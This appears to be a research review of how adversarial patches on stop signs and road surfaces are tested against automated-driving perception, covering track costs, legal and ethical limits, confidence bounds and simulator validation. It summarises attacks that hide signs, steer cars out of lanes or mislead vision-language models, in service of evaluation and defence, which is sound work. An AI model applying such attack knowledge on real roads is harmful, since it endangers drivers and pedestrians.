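The University of Michigan runs Mcity, a closed track built for testing automated vehicles. According to Mcity's *How to schedule time on the test track*, other universities have paid $4,506 for a full day since November 2025, while companies that are not members pay $8,652. Other universities can also hire a driver for $85 an hour and one of Mcity's vehicles for $918 a day. Their daily track rate has risen by 44% in three years, from $3,127 in the price list of Mcity (2022).

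The table shows what three sizes of test would cost at the current university rates, assuming an eight-hour day and one car at a time. It uses Mcity's vehicle rate in place of the cost of renting a suitable commercial car.

| Test | Time on the track | Track | Driver | Vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cars, three runs per sign | 4 half-days | $9,000 | $1,400 | $1,800 | $12,000 |
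| Sample of 100 configurations | 62.5 days | $282,000 | $42,500 | $57,000 | $382,000 |
| Full grid of 16,200 runs | 337.5 days | $1,521,000 | $229,500 | $310,000 | $2,060,000 |

A research group could probably afford the smallest of these tests but would need a large grant for the full grid. The totals exclude the researchers' own salaries, travel, prints and insurance.

Cheaper test sites have stricter limits. The Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) rents out its *Multi area*, which measures 17 by 70 metres, for 40,000 yen a day before tax (a few hundred US dollars). JARI limits speeds there to 20 km/h and warns that it does not ensure confidentiality, which is a drawback for a team that has promised a manufacturer not to reveal which car it is testing.

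Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) benches cost about as much as a few months of track hire. The University of Warwick valued two HIL simulators at £130,000 to £300,000 in a 2016 tender on Contracts Finder, the UK government's procurement site. Florida Polytechnic University received $350,000 from the US National Science Foundation for an HIL facility, according to I-Connect007's *Florida Poly to Boost Autonomous Vehicle Research with New Simulation* (2019). That would pay for about 78 days at Mcity at today's university rate. Both figures are old, and a bench for camera systems may need more equipment.

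A bench can run day and night without a driver. At an assumed one minute per run, it would finish 16,200 runs in about 11 days. But it would test only simulated ink and daylight, so the saving comes from leaving out the parts of the test that need a road.

Printing is a small part of the budget for testing a sign, but a road patch can be large enough to make printing expensive. The 36-metre patches that Sato and colleagues inserted into recorded drives were 5.4 metres wide, an area of 194 square metres. At an assumed $20 per square metre, one copy would cost about $3,900, and a plain control patch of the same size would cost about the same. Cars driving over the patch would also wear it out.

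Some researchers save on prints by reusing equipment or data. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* displayed patches on screens to control their position, size and angle, and used cardboard cut-outs in place of people. This makes a test easier to repeat, although a screen alters the pattern in ways that ink does not. Yuan and Zhang point to APRICOT, a public collection of over 1,000 annotated photographs of printed patches in natural scenes. Other teams can run new detectors on these photographs at almost no cost, but the test is open-loop and limited to patches that someone else designed.

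Public funders have also tried to widen access to tracks. According to the University of Michigan's *$5M to enable remote, next-generation autonomous vehicle testing at Mcity*, the track is investing $5.1 million from the National Science Foundation in remote testing, virtual reality software and real-world datasets. Remote testing would save distant teams the journey, but it would help less with patch experiments if the patch itself were virtual.

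### Safety, law and ethics

A patch that works can injure people, so researchers look for places where nobody else will encounter it. The team that tested commercial cars on the roof of a parking structure made sure nobody could see the patches from a public road. They drove at 5 mph because that was the structure's speed limit.

In the Toyota Camry test, Sato and colleagues put out cardboard boxes only when no other vehicle was in sight at the entrance to the dead-end road, and removed them as soon as the Camry passed. Cardboard let them record a collision without harming the driver or damaging the car.

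The law also restricts what researchers can do on a public road. Section 21464 of California's Vehicle Code prohibits people without lawful authority from attaching material to an official traffic sign. In England and Wales, section 132 of the Highways Act 1980 makes it an offence to paint or fix a mark on the surface of a highway without consent, legal authorisation or a reasonable excuse. A road authority could give permission, but it would then have to close the road or accept the danger to other drivers. Researchers avoid most of these problems by putting up their own signs on private land. Private tracks also have conditions, such as Mcity's requirement that outside users sign a track agreement and provide proof of liability insurance.

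University ethics boards mainly review research on human participants, so they may not examine the risk to traffic. Sato and colleagues sought such a review before surveying 100 people about whether they would take over the steering when they saw a dirty road patch. The board classified the survey as exempt because it collected no identifying information and did not target a sensitive group. The exemption did not cover the Camry runs. A driver who comes across a test patch by chance may not count as a participant, even though the patch could endanger them without their consent.

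Ethical precautions can also make a result harder to check. Because the team agreed not to name the four commercial cars, nobody else can knowingly repeat a result on the same model. Some researchers withhold technical details for similar reasons. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of attacks on vehicle sensors (not either of the two reviews with the same short title mentioned earlier), comes with analysis data and proof-of-concept code but omits exploit code and any details that would make physical attacks easier to reproduce. The survey also involved no tests on live vehicles.

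### What low speed changes

A car at 28 mph has about 31 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 5 mph, which is a good reason to test slowly. But speed also affects the camera image and the time the car has to react. The table uses the earlier assumptions: a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a sign 3 metres to the side, an exposure of 10 milliseconds, a deceleration of 6.0 m/s² and 20 frames a second.

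| Speed | Where it applies | Smear at 10 m, in pixels | Stopping distance | Frames over 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | Parking roof | 0.8 | 0.4 m | 447 |
| 12 mph (20 km/h) | JARI's low-speed area | 2.0 | 2.6 m | 180 |
| 28 mph | Minimum for OpenPilot on the Camry | 4.5 | 13 m | 80 |
| 35 mph | Typical limit on US city streets | 5.6 | 20 m | 64 |

At 5 mph, the camera records the pattern with hardly any motion blur, which helps the patch. But the low speed also makes a hiding attack harder, because the detector gets about seven times as many frames as at 35 mph and the car could stop for a sign that it recognised only half a metre before the line. These effects work in opposite directions, so researchers can't convert a success rate at 5 mph into one at 35 mph with a simple correction.

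Some driving functions don't work at low speed. OpenPilot has a minimum speed, so the Camry test could not have used the parking roof or JARI's cheap area. Researchers can test safely at normal speed by running a second copy of the network that doesn't control the car, as Zhou and colleagues did, but only if they have access to the software.

### Light and weather that researchers can repeat

Conditions can change between runs even in a short outdoor test. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* compares two recordings of a pedestrian, one with the patch and one without, filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h. Both used the same car, phone and pedestrian, but the paper notes that the background, weather, light and exact positions may have differed.

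An indoor hall makes some of these conditions repeatable. The team that tested commercial cars suggested using one, but knew of no earlier security research on automated driving that had done so, and doubted whether indoor lighting could accurately imitate outdoor conditions. JARI's *Specific Environment Area* describes a hall with three lanes, each 200 metres long. Its ordinary lamps provide only 200 to 1,600 lux. A movable sun lamp can produce 20,000 to 35,000 lux, which includes the range measured on the parking roof. But the sun lamp is meant to imitate a low sun, and a single lamp does not light a sign from all sides as an open sky does.

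Testing in artificial rain takes much longer than testing in dry conditions. JARI's hall can produce 50 millimetres of rain an hour over its whole length for 30 minutes, then needs about 120 minutes to refill its water supply. An eight-hour day therefore allows four half-hour periods of rain, or 12 runs at ten minutes each. If half of the 16,200 runs had to be in rain, they would take 675 days. Wetting only half of the hall might reduce the time, but would leave less wet road for the approach.

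Fog in a hall also varies from one moment to the next. In the study of the French hall, the detector YOLOv3 scored 0.59 out of 1 at a visibility of 23 metres, 0.54 at 22 metres and 0.64 at 24 to 26 metres. A difference of a metre or two changed the score by about 8%, with no attack involved. Researchers testing a patch would have to alternate clean and patched runs to avoid mistaking this drift for an effect of the patch.

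The same study compared the artificial fog with fog added digitally to clear images. Across all pedestrians, the detector scored 0.56 in the hall and 0.50 to 0.51 in the digital fog. The hall is still valuable because cameras film real droplets there, but it was too small for most driving tests. *Test Sites*, a description of test facilities by the Swedish research institute RISE, gives the hall's length as 30 metres, and a car needs half of that just to stop from 30 mph. Cerema, the French public agency that runs the hall, announced that a larger one would open in October 2024.

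Researchers testing outdoors have to wait for the weather they need. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, reports in *How do autonomous vehicles react to the weather?* that it and the National Physical Laboratory spent around two years testing sensors at one site in rain, hail, sunshine and fog. They found that sensor performance was related to the weather, but said more study was needed. A patch test would face the same unpredictable weather, and the printed pattern would age while the team waited.

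### Closed software and changing targets

Researchers testing a commercial car usually see only what the driver sees. If the display shows a stop sign despite the patch, they can't tell whether the camera didn't capture the pattern, the patch didn't transfer to the car's model, or the system kept an earlier detection in memory. More runs on the one vulnerable stop-sign function would have measured its failure rate more precisely but wouldn't have shown why it failed.

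Open-source software such as OpenPilot solves this problem because researchers can record the output of every stage. But results from OpenPilot apply to other systems only if those systems make similar errors, and researchers test commercial cars to find out whether they do.

Software updates can also change the target system during a test. Many manufacturers send them over the mobile network, and a programme of 338 test days would probably span several. The dirty road patches' lower success on other versions of OpenPilot suggests that an update can matter a great deal. Researchers can record the version number and begin every session by testing a clean sign and one reference patch. If the reference result changes, they can't simply combine the old and new runs, though weather or wear may also be the cause.

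Responsible disclosure can also prevent replication. Researchers who find a weakness should report it, and the manufacturer may then correct it before anyone else has repeated the test.

### Rebuilding an attack from its publication

Researchers also need the patch, and a published paper may not contain enough information to make it. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, an attack that makes a classifier misread traffic signs. They chose it partly because its creators had published code and documentation.

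GRAPHITE first optimises a pattern that typically covers the whole sign, under many random changes of angle and light. It then removes the areas that contribute least to the attack and optimises the rest again. It repeats this until the attack fails, and keeps the last pattern that worked.

Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version. The paper did not describe every step precisely, and some settings appeared only in the code, which had faults they had to fix. Their version then produced very similar images. The table shows the average success rate for ten types of German traffic sign over a set of digital transformations.

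| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Published result | 77.53% |
| Rebuilt, with the original transformations | 75.37% |
| Rebuilt, with no transformations | 68.44% |
| Rebuilt, with a different set of transformations | 54.97% |

They had therefore reproduced the published number almost exactly, but only with the original choice of transformations. The drop to about 55% suggests that the attack was partly tuned to that choice. The cause is harder to identify because it is not entirely clear whether they changed the transformations when optimising the patch, when testing it, or both. In a further digital test, the rate fell from 70% to 23% when they changed the perspective, and to between 7% and 18% when they also rotated the patch and changed its hue, brightness and saturation.

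They then printed patches on ordinary office paper and attached them to a real stop sign in a laboratory. A small change in camera angle could make the attack succeed or fail, while changes in lighting mattered less. They report no success rate for these prints. They conclude that, despite their expertise, they could not find a reliable way to make robust physical patches in the limited time they had, and that an attack on a real road would take considerable resources and knowledge.

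Hamon and Junklewitz's result is good evidence that publication alone does not make an attack easy to repeat. It is weaker evidence about how hard attacks are in general, because they studied one method and did not try to optimise their prints for their own printer and camera. A team with more time might have succeeded.

Wang and colleagues asked the creators of the stop-sign attacks for their code but did not get it. The later team, which tested the commercial cars, consulted the creators of all three attacks and still considered an exact copy impossible. The team said its success rates probably differed from the published ones because the settings and the real-world images used for optimisation were different. It promised to release its own code and data.

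Having the original image of a patch may not be enough to reproduce an attack. When Wang and colleagues tested the SIB creators' image against Faster R-CNN, the patch hid the sign in about 47% of frames between 40 and 45 metres and in no frames at any shorter distance. They suggest that their copy of Faster R-CNN had different weights from the one the creators attacked. To repeat an experiment exactly, a team needs the image, the model's weights and the test conditions.

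### Which limits money could remove

More funding could remove most of the limit on the number of runs. The full grid would cost about $2.1 million, less than half of what the National Science Foundation gave Mcity for remote testing. A larger budget would also pay for tests at higher speeds on a closed track, fresh prints, several cars and time in a weather hall. Published tests therefore have small samples partly because of what funders have chosen to support.

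Outside teams need the manufacturer's consent to access closed software. A manufacturer has the model's weights, can record every stage and can keep a test car on one software version, so it could run a far more informative test than any outside team. It could pay an independent team to run this test, but if the contract kept the car's identity secret, others still could not repeat it. If an attack's original code or weights are lost and can't be recovered, a team can pay someone to rebuild the attack, but the new patch may be stronger or weaker than the original.

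Researchers can't film a patched sign and a clean one in exactly the same natural weather, however much they spend. But they can measure the weather and do enough runs to average out some of the variation.

Danger to other people is the strictest limit on tests in ordinary traffic. Even if a human drove the test car and the patch did not affect its driving, other cars with automated functions would pass the patched sign or road surface, and their drivers would not have agreed to take part.

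## What a simulated result, or a failed road test, allows one to conclude

A full grid of road tests would take 16,200 runs, so people who judge a patch attack usually have a simulated result, a few road runs, or both. Without further evidence, they can't conclude from a successful simulation that roads are at risk, or from a failed road test that cars are safe.

### When a simulated success is a false alarm

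A simulated test of an attack and the corresponding real test can turn out in four ways.

| | Works in the real test | Fails in the real test |
|---|---|---|
| Works in simulation | Agreement | False alarm |
| Fails in simulation | Miss | Agreement |

Anyone who infers a risk on roads from a simulated success assumes that false alarms, attacks that work in simulation but not in reality, are rare. The DonkeyCar experiment by Stocco and colleagues allows a rough check of this assumption, because their published totals determine how many of the 36 attacks worked in both settings, only in simulation, only in the physical test, or in neither. An attack counted as working if the car left the track.

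| | Physical car left the track | Physical car stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car left the track | 22 | 10 |
| Simulated car stayed on the track | 0 | 4 |

Of the 32 attacks that worked in simulation, 10 (31%) were false alarms that failed on the physical car. They failed even though the researchers added the patterns digitally, so the attacks didn't have to survive printing or daylight. The percentage doesn't carry over to printed patches, both for that reason and because the researchers trained separate networks for the two cars.

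A simulated success shows that the tested software makes a particular error when it receives particular images. If the simulation runs in a closed loop, it also shows that the error can lead to a wrong manoeuvre. This may be reason enough for a developer to investigate the software. A claim about risk on roads also requires evidence about printing, transfer and the rest of the vehicle. That risk also depends on how often anyone would put up such a patch, which no driving test measures.

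### Why researchers rarely find misses

The DonkeyCar experiment found no misses, but it had little chance of finding any. Only four attacks failed in simulation, and all four targeted Chauffeur, the network that no attack pushed off the physical track. Even if the four were independent, zero misses would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%.

In the same experiment, the simulation failed to predict many of the physical car's failures under other disturbances. Stocco and colleagues list 86 tests with altered images, nearly all with ordinary problems such as blur or noise, in which the simulated car completed its lap without leaving the track. The physical car left the track in 25 of these tests (29%).

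Researchers seldom look for misses, which are patches that fail in simulation but would work on the road. Suppose a team simulates 100 patches, finds that 40 work, and tests the best ten outdoors. It may find several false alarms, but it can't find a miss because it never prints the 60 that failed. The optimisation also discards many intermediate patterns because of their simulated scores.

To estimate the miss rate, the team would have to print and test a random sample of the 60 failed patches. This is unattractive because track time is expensive and most of the patches would probably have no effect.

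### What a failed road test rules out

Suppose a patch has the same probability p of succeeding in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of no success in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound at 95% one-sided confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a patch fails in all three runs of a road test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 63%, because a patch that works on 63% of approaches would still fail three times in a row in about one of every 20 such tests. If a patch succeeds in all n runs, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/n), which is 37% for three runs.

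| Runs | Highest plausible success rate after no successes | Lowest plausible success rate after only successes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |

This method gives a lower bound of 74% for the Camry, which collided in all ten runs. The 69% given earlier comes from a two-sided interval, which allows for a 2.5% error at each end.

In the tests of commercial cars, each of the 28 combinations that never succeeded had only three runs, so each could have a true success rate of up to 63%. Combining runs gives a tighter bound on the average. Car 1 recognised the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs, which puts the average success rate of the six patches on that car below about 15%, although one of the six could still work much more often.

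These bounds are too optimistic if the runs share a cause of failure, such as a bad print or the angle of the sun that afternoon. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of runs:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical results. If a team makes 30 runs in five afternoons of six runs each, and ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 30 / 3.5, or about 9. Thirty failures are then consistent with a success rate as high as about 30%, compared with 10% if the runs were independent.

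The bounds also apply only to the conditions tested. Even many failures at 5 mph in sunshine do not bound a patch's success rate at 35 mph or in the rain.

A failed test is easier to interpret if the researchers also run the surrogate model on footage from the same approach to the patch. If the patch fools the surrogate but not the car, poor transfer or the car's tracking is a likely explanation. If it doesn't fool the surrogate either, the print or the light may be the cause, and the researchers can conclude little about the car from the test.

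Even thousands of failed tests of one patch would not show that other patches fail too. For example, Wang and colleagues redesigned stop-sign patches that had failed in simulation, and the new versions often worked in the same simulation. Failed attacks can make it more plausible that a car is safe from every patch someone might print, but they can't prove it, and one well-controlled success would refute it.

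### Validating a simulator for a stated use

Developers can test whether a simulator is accurate enough for a particular purpose, though they can't show that it is accurate for every purpose. Suppose a team wants to predict whether a patch on a stop sign will make one model of car cross the stop line at 25 to 35 mph in dry daylight. The team would drive the real car past a set of printed patches, then simulate the same approaches with the same driving software, patches, speeds and sun position. It would pair each real run with its simulated counterpart.

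The set has to include patches that fail in simulation, because only these can reveal attacks that work on the road but not in the simulator. It also needs clean signs, signs with a plain patch, and attacks that only just succeed or fail. The team should keep these pairs separate from any data it used to tune the simulator. Otherwise it may be measuring how well it adjusted the simulator to known results.

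The most direct way to compare a simulation with a road test is to check whether the car stopped in each. If the two agree in all of 30 independent pairs, the true rate of disagreement could still be up to about 10%. Bringing that bound below 5% takes 59 pairs with no disagreements.

A single percentage for how often simulation and road tests agree can hide the most dangerous errors. If 95 of 100 patches fail on the road, a simulator that always predicts failure is right 95% of the time but misses all five patches that work. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks that publish the full pass/fail table and separate routine scenarios from those close to the limit. They also want researchers to say whether a method aims to reduce false alarms or misses, because stricter criteria that reduce misses may produce more false alarms.

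A simulation and a road test can also give the same verdict by luck. Suppose the simulated car detects a patched sign at 38 metres and the real car only at 18 metres. At 25 mph both can stop, because they need about 10 metres. At 35 mph they need about 20 metres, so only the simulated car stops in time. Comparing the cars' whole trajectories, including where each detected the sign and how its speed changed, could reveal the error at 25 mph, even though both cars stopped.

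Agreement between averages is much weaker evidence than agreement between matched runs. When Yuan and Zhang pasted flat patches onto images, the overall success rate was 93.54% consistent with that of printed patches. But this method greatly overestimated success in close views at steep angles, and its errors in different conditions partly cancelled out in the overall rate.

A simulator that reproduces ordinary driving well may still reproduce attacks poorly. Yuan and Zhang use the term "attack-behavior fidelity" for the requirement that a patch succeed and fail in the test under the same conditions as in reality. A slight error in colour may leave the car's response to a clean sign unchanged but remove the effect of a patch. The team therefore has to validate the simulator with patches, not just clean signs.

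Lambertenghi and colleagues note that repeating simulated runs reduces random variation but leaves systematic modelling errors in place. They also warn that results from several simulators may match each other and still differ from those of physical tests.

The team should state which conditions its pairs covered. A result for dry daylight and one camera wouldn't justify using the simulator at night or for a car with a different camera.

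### What published studies compare their simulations with

The October 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows how often reality-gap researchers make such comparisons. For each study, Lambertenghi's team recorded the reference, which is what the researchers compared their simulation or method with, and divided it into the scene, the sensing and the control of the vehicle.

| What the studies reported | Studies, out of 235 |
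|---|---|
| Some procedure for evaluation or measurement | 222 |
| A direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality | 132 |
| A reference with real scene, sensing and control | 55 |
| Such a reference, including a physical experiment | 50 |
| A safety outcome, such as collisions | 34 |
| Pass/fail or disengagement rates | 8 |
| No public code, data or other material | 188 |

A disengagement is a moment when the automated system stops driving, often because a person takes over.

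More than half of the studies compare simulation directly with reality, but many of them compare only part of the driving task. In 49 studies, the reference had a real scene and real sensing but no vehicle control. Recorded street images are a suitable reference for testing a detector, but not for testing whether a simulated car brakes like a real one.

The 8 studies that report pass/fail or disengagement rates come closest to comparing simulated and real verdicts, as a patch test requires. Some of the 26 studies that report collision rates could also be used this way. But the survey only counts metrics, so it does not show how many studies paired individual simulated verdicts with real ones.

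The survey covers driving tests in general, so its figures don't measure how well patch researchers validate their simulators. It also draws on one database of peer-reviewed work and omits unpublished industrial tests. Manufacturers may have better evidence than the published studies suggest, but outsiders can't check it. Outsiders also can't easily check the 80% of published studies that report no public material.

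### What regulators require of virtual tests

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is in force and sets rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that submits virtual tests as evidence must first pass a credibility assessment, which considers five properties of the simulation:

- capability: what it can do, and the risks of relying on it
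- accuracy: how well it reproduces the target data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the driving system and its operating conditions.

The manufacturer must document its assumptions, the sources of uncertainty, and the scenarios it used for validation, including the limits of their parameters. It must keep every software version that produced data for certification and be able to trace each result to its set-up. If a simulation contains random elements, the manufacturer must describe how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. The approval authority examines this documentation, and the assessment defines the "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulation tool.

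This is close to the validation for a stated use described above, and few academic papers on patches document their simulations so fully. But the rules rely heavily on the manufacturer's own account, including its justification for the remaining reality gap. CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems*, a notice on a European website about automated mobility, reports that the Commission has published a first interpretation of the Regulation with six appendixes, one of which gives technical guidance on the credibility assessment.

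The Regulation doesn't apply to ordinary driver assistance, so it doesn't cover the sign recognition in the four commercial cars or OpenPilot's lane centring. Since 2022, fully automated vehicles have entered the EU market under a scheme limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. In March 2026, the European Commission began to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking, but left the credibility rules unchanged.

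The Regulation's performance requirements address deliberate attacks mainly by restricting access. The driving system must be protected from unauthorised access under UN Regulation No 155, on vehicle cyber security, and its stored data must be protected from manipulation. Someone can put a patch on a sign without any access to the car. The Regulation's definition of operational safety covers hazards from missed and false detections, from environmental conditions such as shadows and sunlight, and from reasonably foreseeable misuse or errors by the vehicle's occupants and other road users. The definition doesn't mention deliberate attacks, and it is unclear whether someone who patches a sign would count as a road user whose misuse is foreseeable.

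An approval authority could still argue that a missed stop sign is a hazard whatever caused it, since the system must detect traffic signs and road markings. In one required physical test, which is loosely related to appearing attacks, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. Passing would show some resistance to false alarms from the road surface, but not how the car responds to a pattern optimised to be detected as a vehicle.

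The United Nations rules for driverless systems, adopted in June 2026, also set credibility criteria for virtual tests, but it is unclear whether they go further than the EU's rules on patches. They can't take effect before the end of 2026, because governments normally have six months to object to a new regulation under the 1958 Agreement, the treaty behind UN vehicle regulations. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention older UN guidelines on assessing virtual tests and argue that researchers still need to turn the aims of such guidelines into measurable criteria for specific claims.

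A simulator's credibility assessment is not direct evidence that a car resists adversarial patches, and neither is an approval based on it, because the assessment might establish that the simulator is accurate for ordinary traffic in daylight without having included any patched signs.

### Choosing attacks for road tests

A team with a few days on a track has to choose which simulated attacks to test, and severity is a sensible first criterion. An attack that makes a car leave its lane at 45 mph deserves more track time than one that briefly changes a symbol on the display. The team should judge severity by what the car does rather than by the size of the detector's error.

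The attack should also work across a range of conditions in simulation. Yuan and Zhang describe this range as the patch's operational envelope:

E = {θ in Θ such that S(θ) = 1}

The simulation tests whether the attack succeeds under each of a set of viewing conditions, such as distances and camera angles. To hide a stop sign, a patch has to work at distances beyond the car's braking distance, so one that works from every angle but only within 5 metres would be a poor choice for a road test. The patch should also do better than a plain patch in the same simulation. Otherwise the road test may only confirm that covering a sign makes it harder to detect.

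The team then has to consider how much it would learn from a result. If simulation correctly predicts a 90% success rate, the chance of three independent runs all failing is only 1 in 1,000, so three runs could provide strong evidence against the prediction. If the predicted rate is 20%, the chance of three failures is 51%, and the team would need 14 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. A few runs are therefore best used for attacks with high predicted rates, provided that there is doubt about whether they will work. The team can also learn more from a test if the car runs open software, because it can then find out which stage stopped the attack.

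The table applies these criteria to four attacks described earlier.

| Attack | Possible harm | Robustness in simulation | What a road test would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned FTE stop-sign patch against YOLOv5 | Car crosses the stop line | Violations in 80% of runs at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph | Whether detection rates from filmed signs predict what a moving car does |
| Full-size dirty road patch against OpenPilot | Car leaves its lane | Worked from all 18 starting positions in both scenarios | Whether a printed pattern can steer a moving car in a closed loop |
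| Patch from *Off the Rails* | Collision | Worked on one driving log, but had little effect on one planner across many | Little, until a pattern works in more scenes |
| Bus-shelter patch against vision-language models | Car accelerates towards a pedestrian | One crossing, with no plain poster for comparison | Little, until simulation separates the pattern from the effect of any poster |

The stop-sign patch is probably the best one to test first. It is small and cheap to print, its predicted success rate is high, and Wang and colleagues have already filmed it outdoors. The test mainly still needs a real car that runs the same detector and responds to its output. The dirty road patch could cause more serious harm, but it needs a much larger print and a track long enough to reach OpenPilot's minimum speed.

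To look for misses, the team should also reserve some runs for patches that failed in simulation, preferably those that only just failed. Stocco and colleagues tested a similar idea on their 86 successful simulated laps. They ran each camera image through the network several times with random parts switched off, and measured uncertainty by the spread of the predicted steering angles. Of the 25 laps that failed on the physical car, 21 were among the 42 with high uncertainty and 4 were among the other 44.

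Testing about half of the laps would have found 84% of the misses. This method needs access to the network. It was tried mainly on ordinary disturbances with a small car, so it might work less well for patches. Testing a random sample of the remaining failures would guard against relying too heavily on the simulator's signs of uncertainty.
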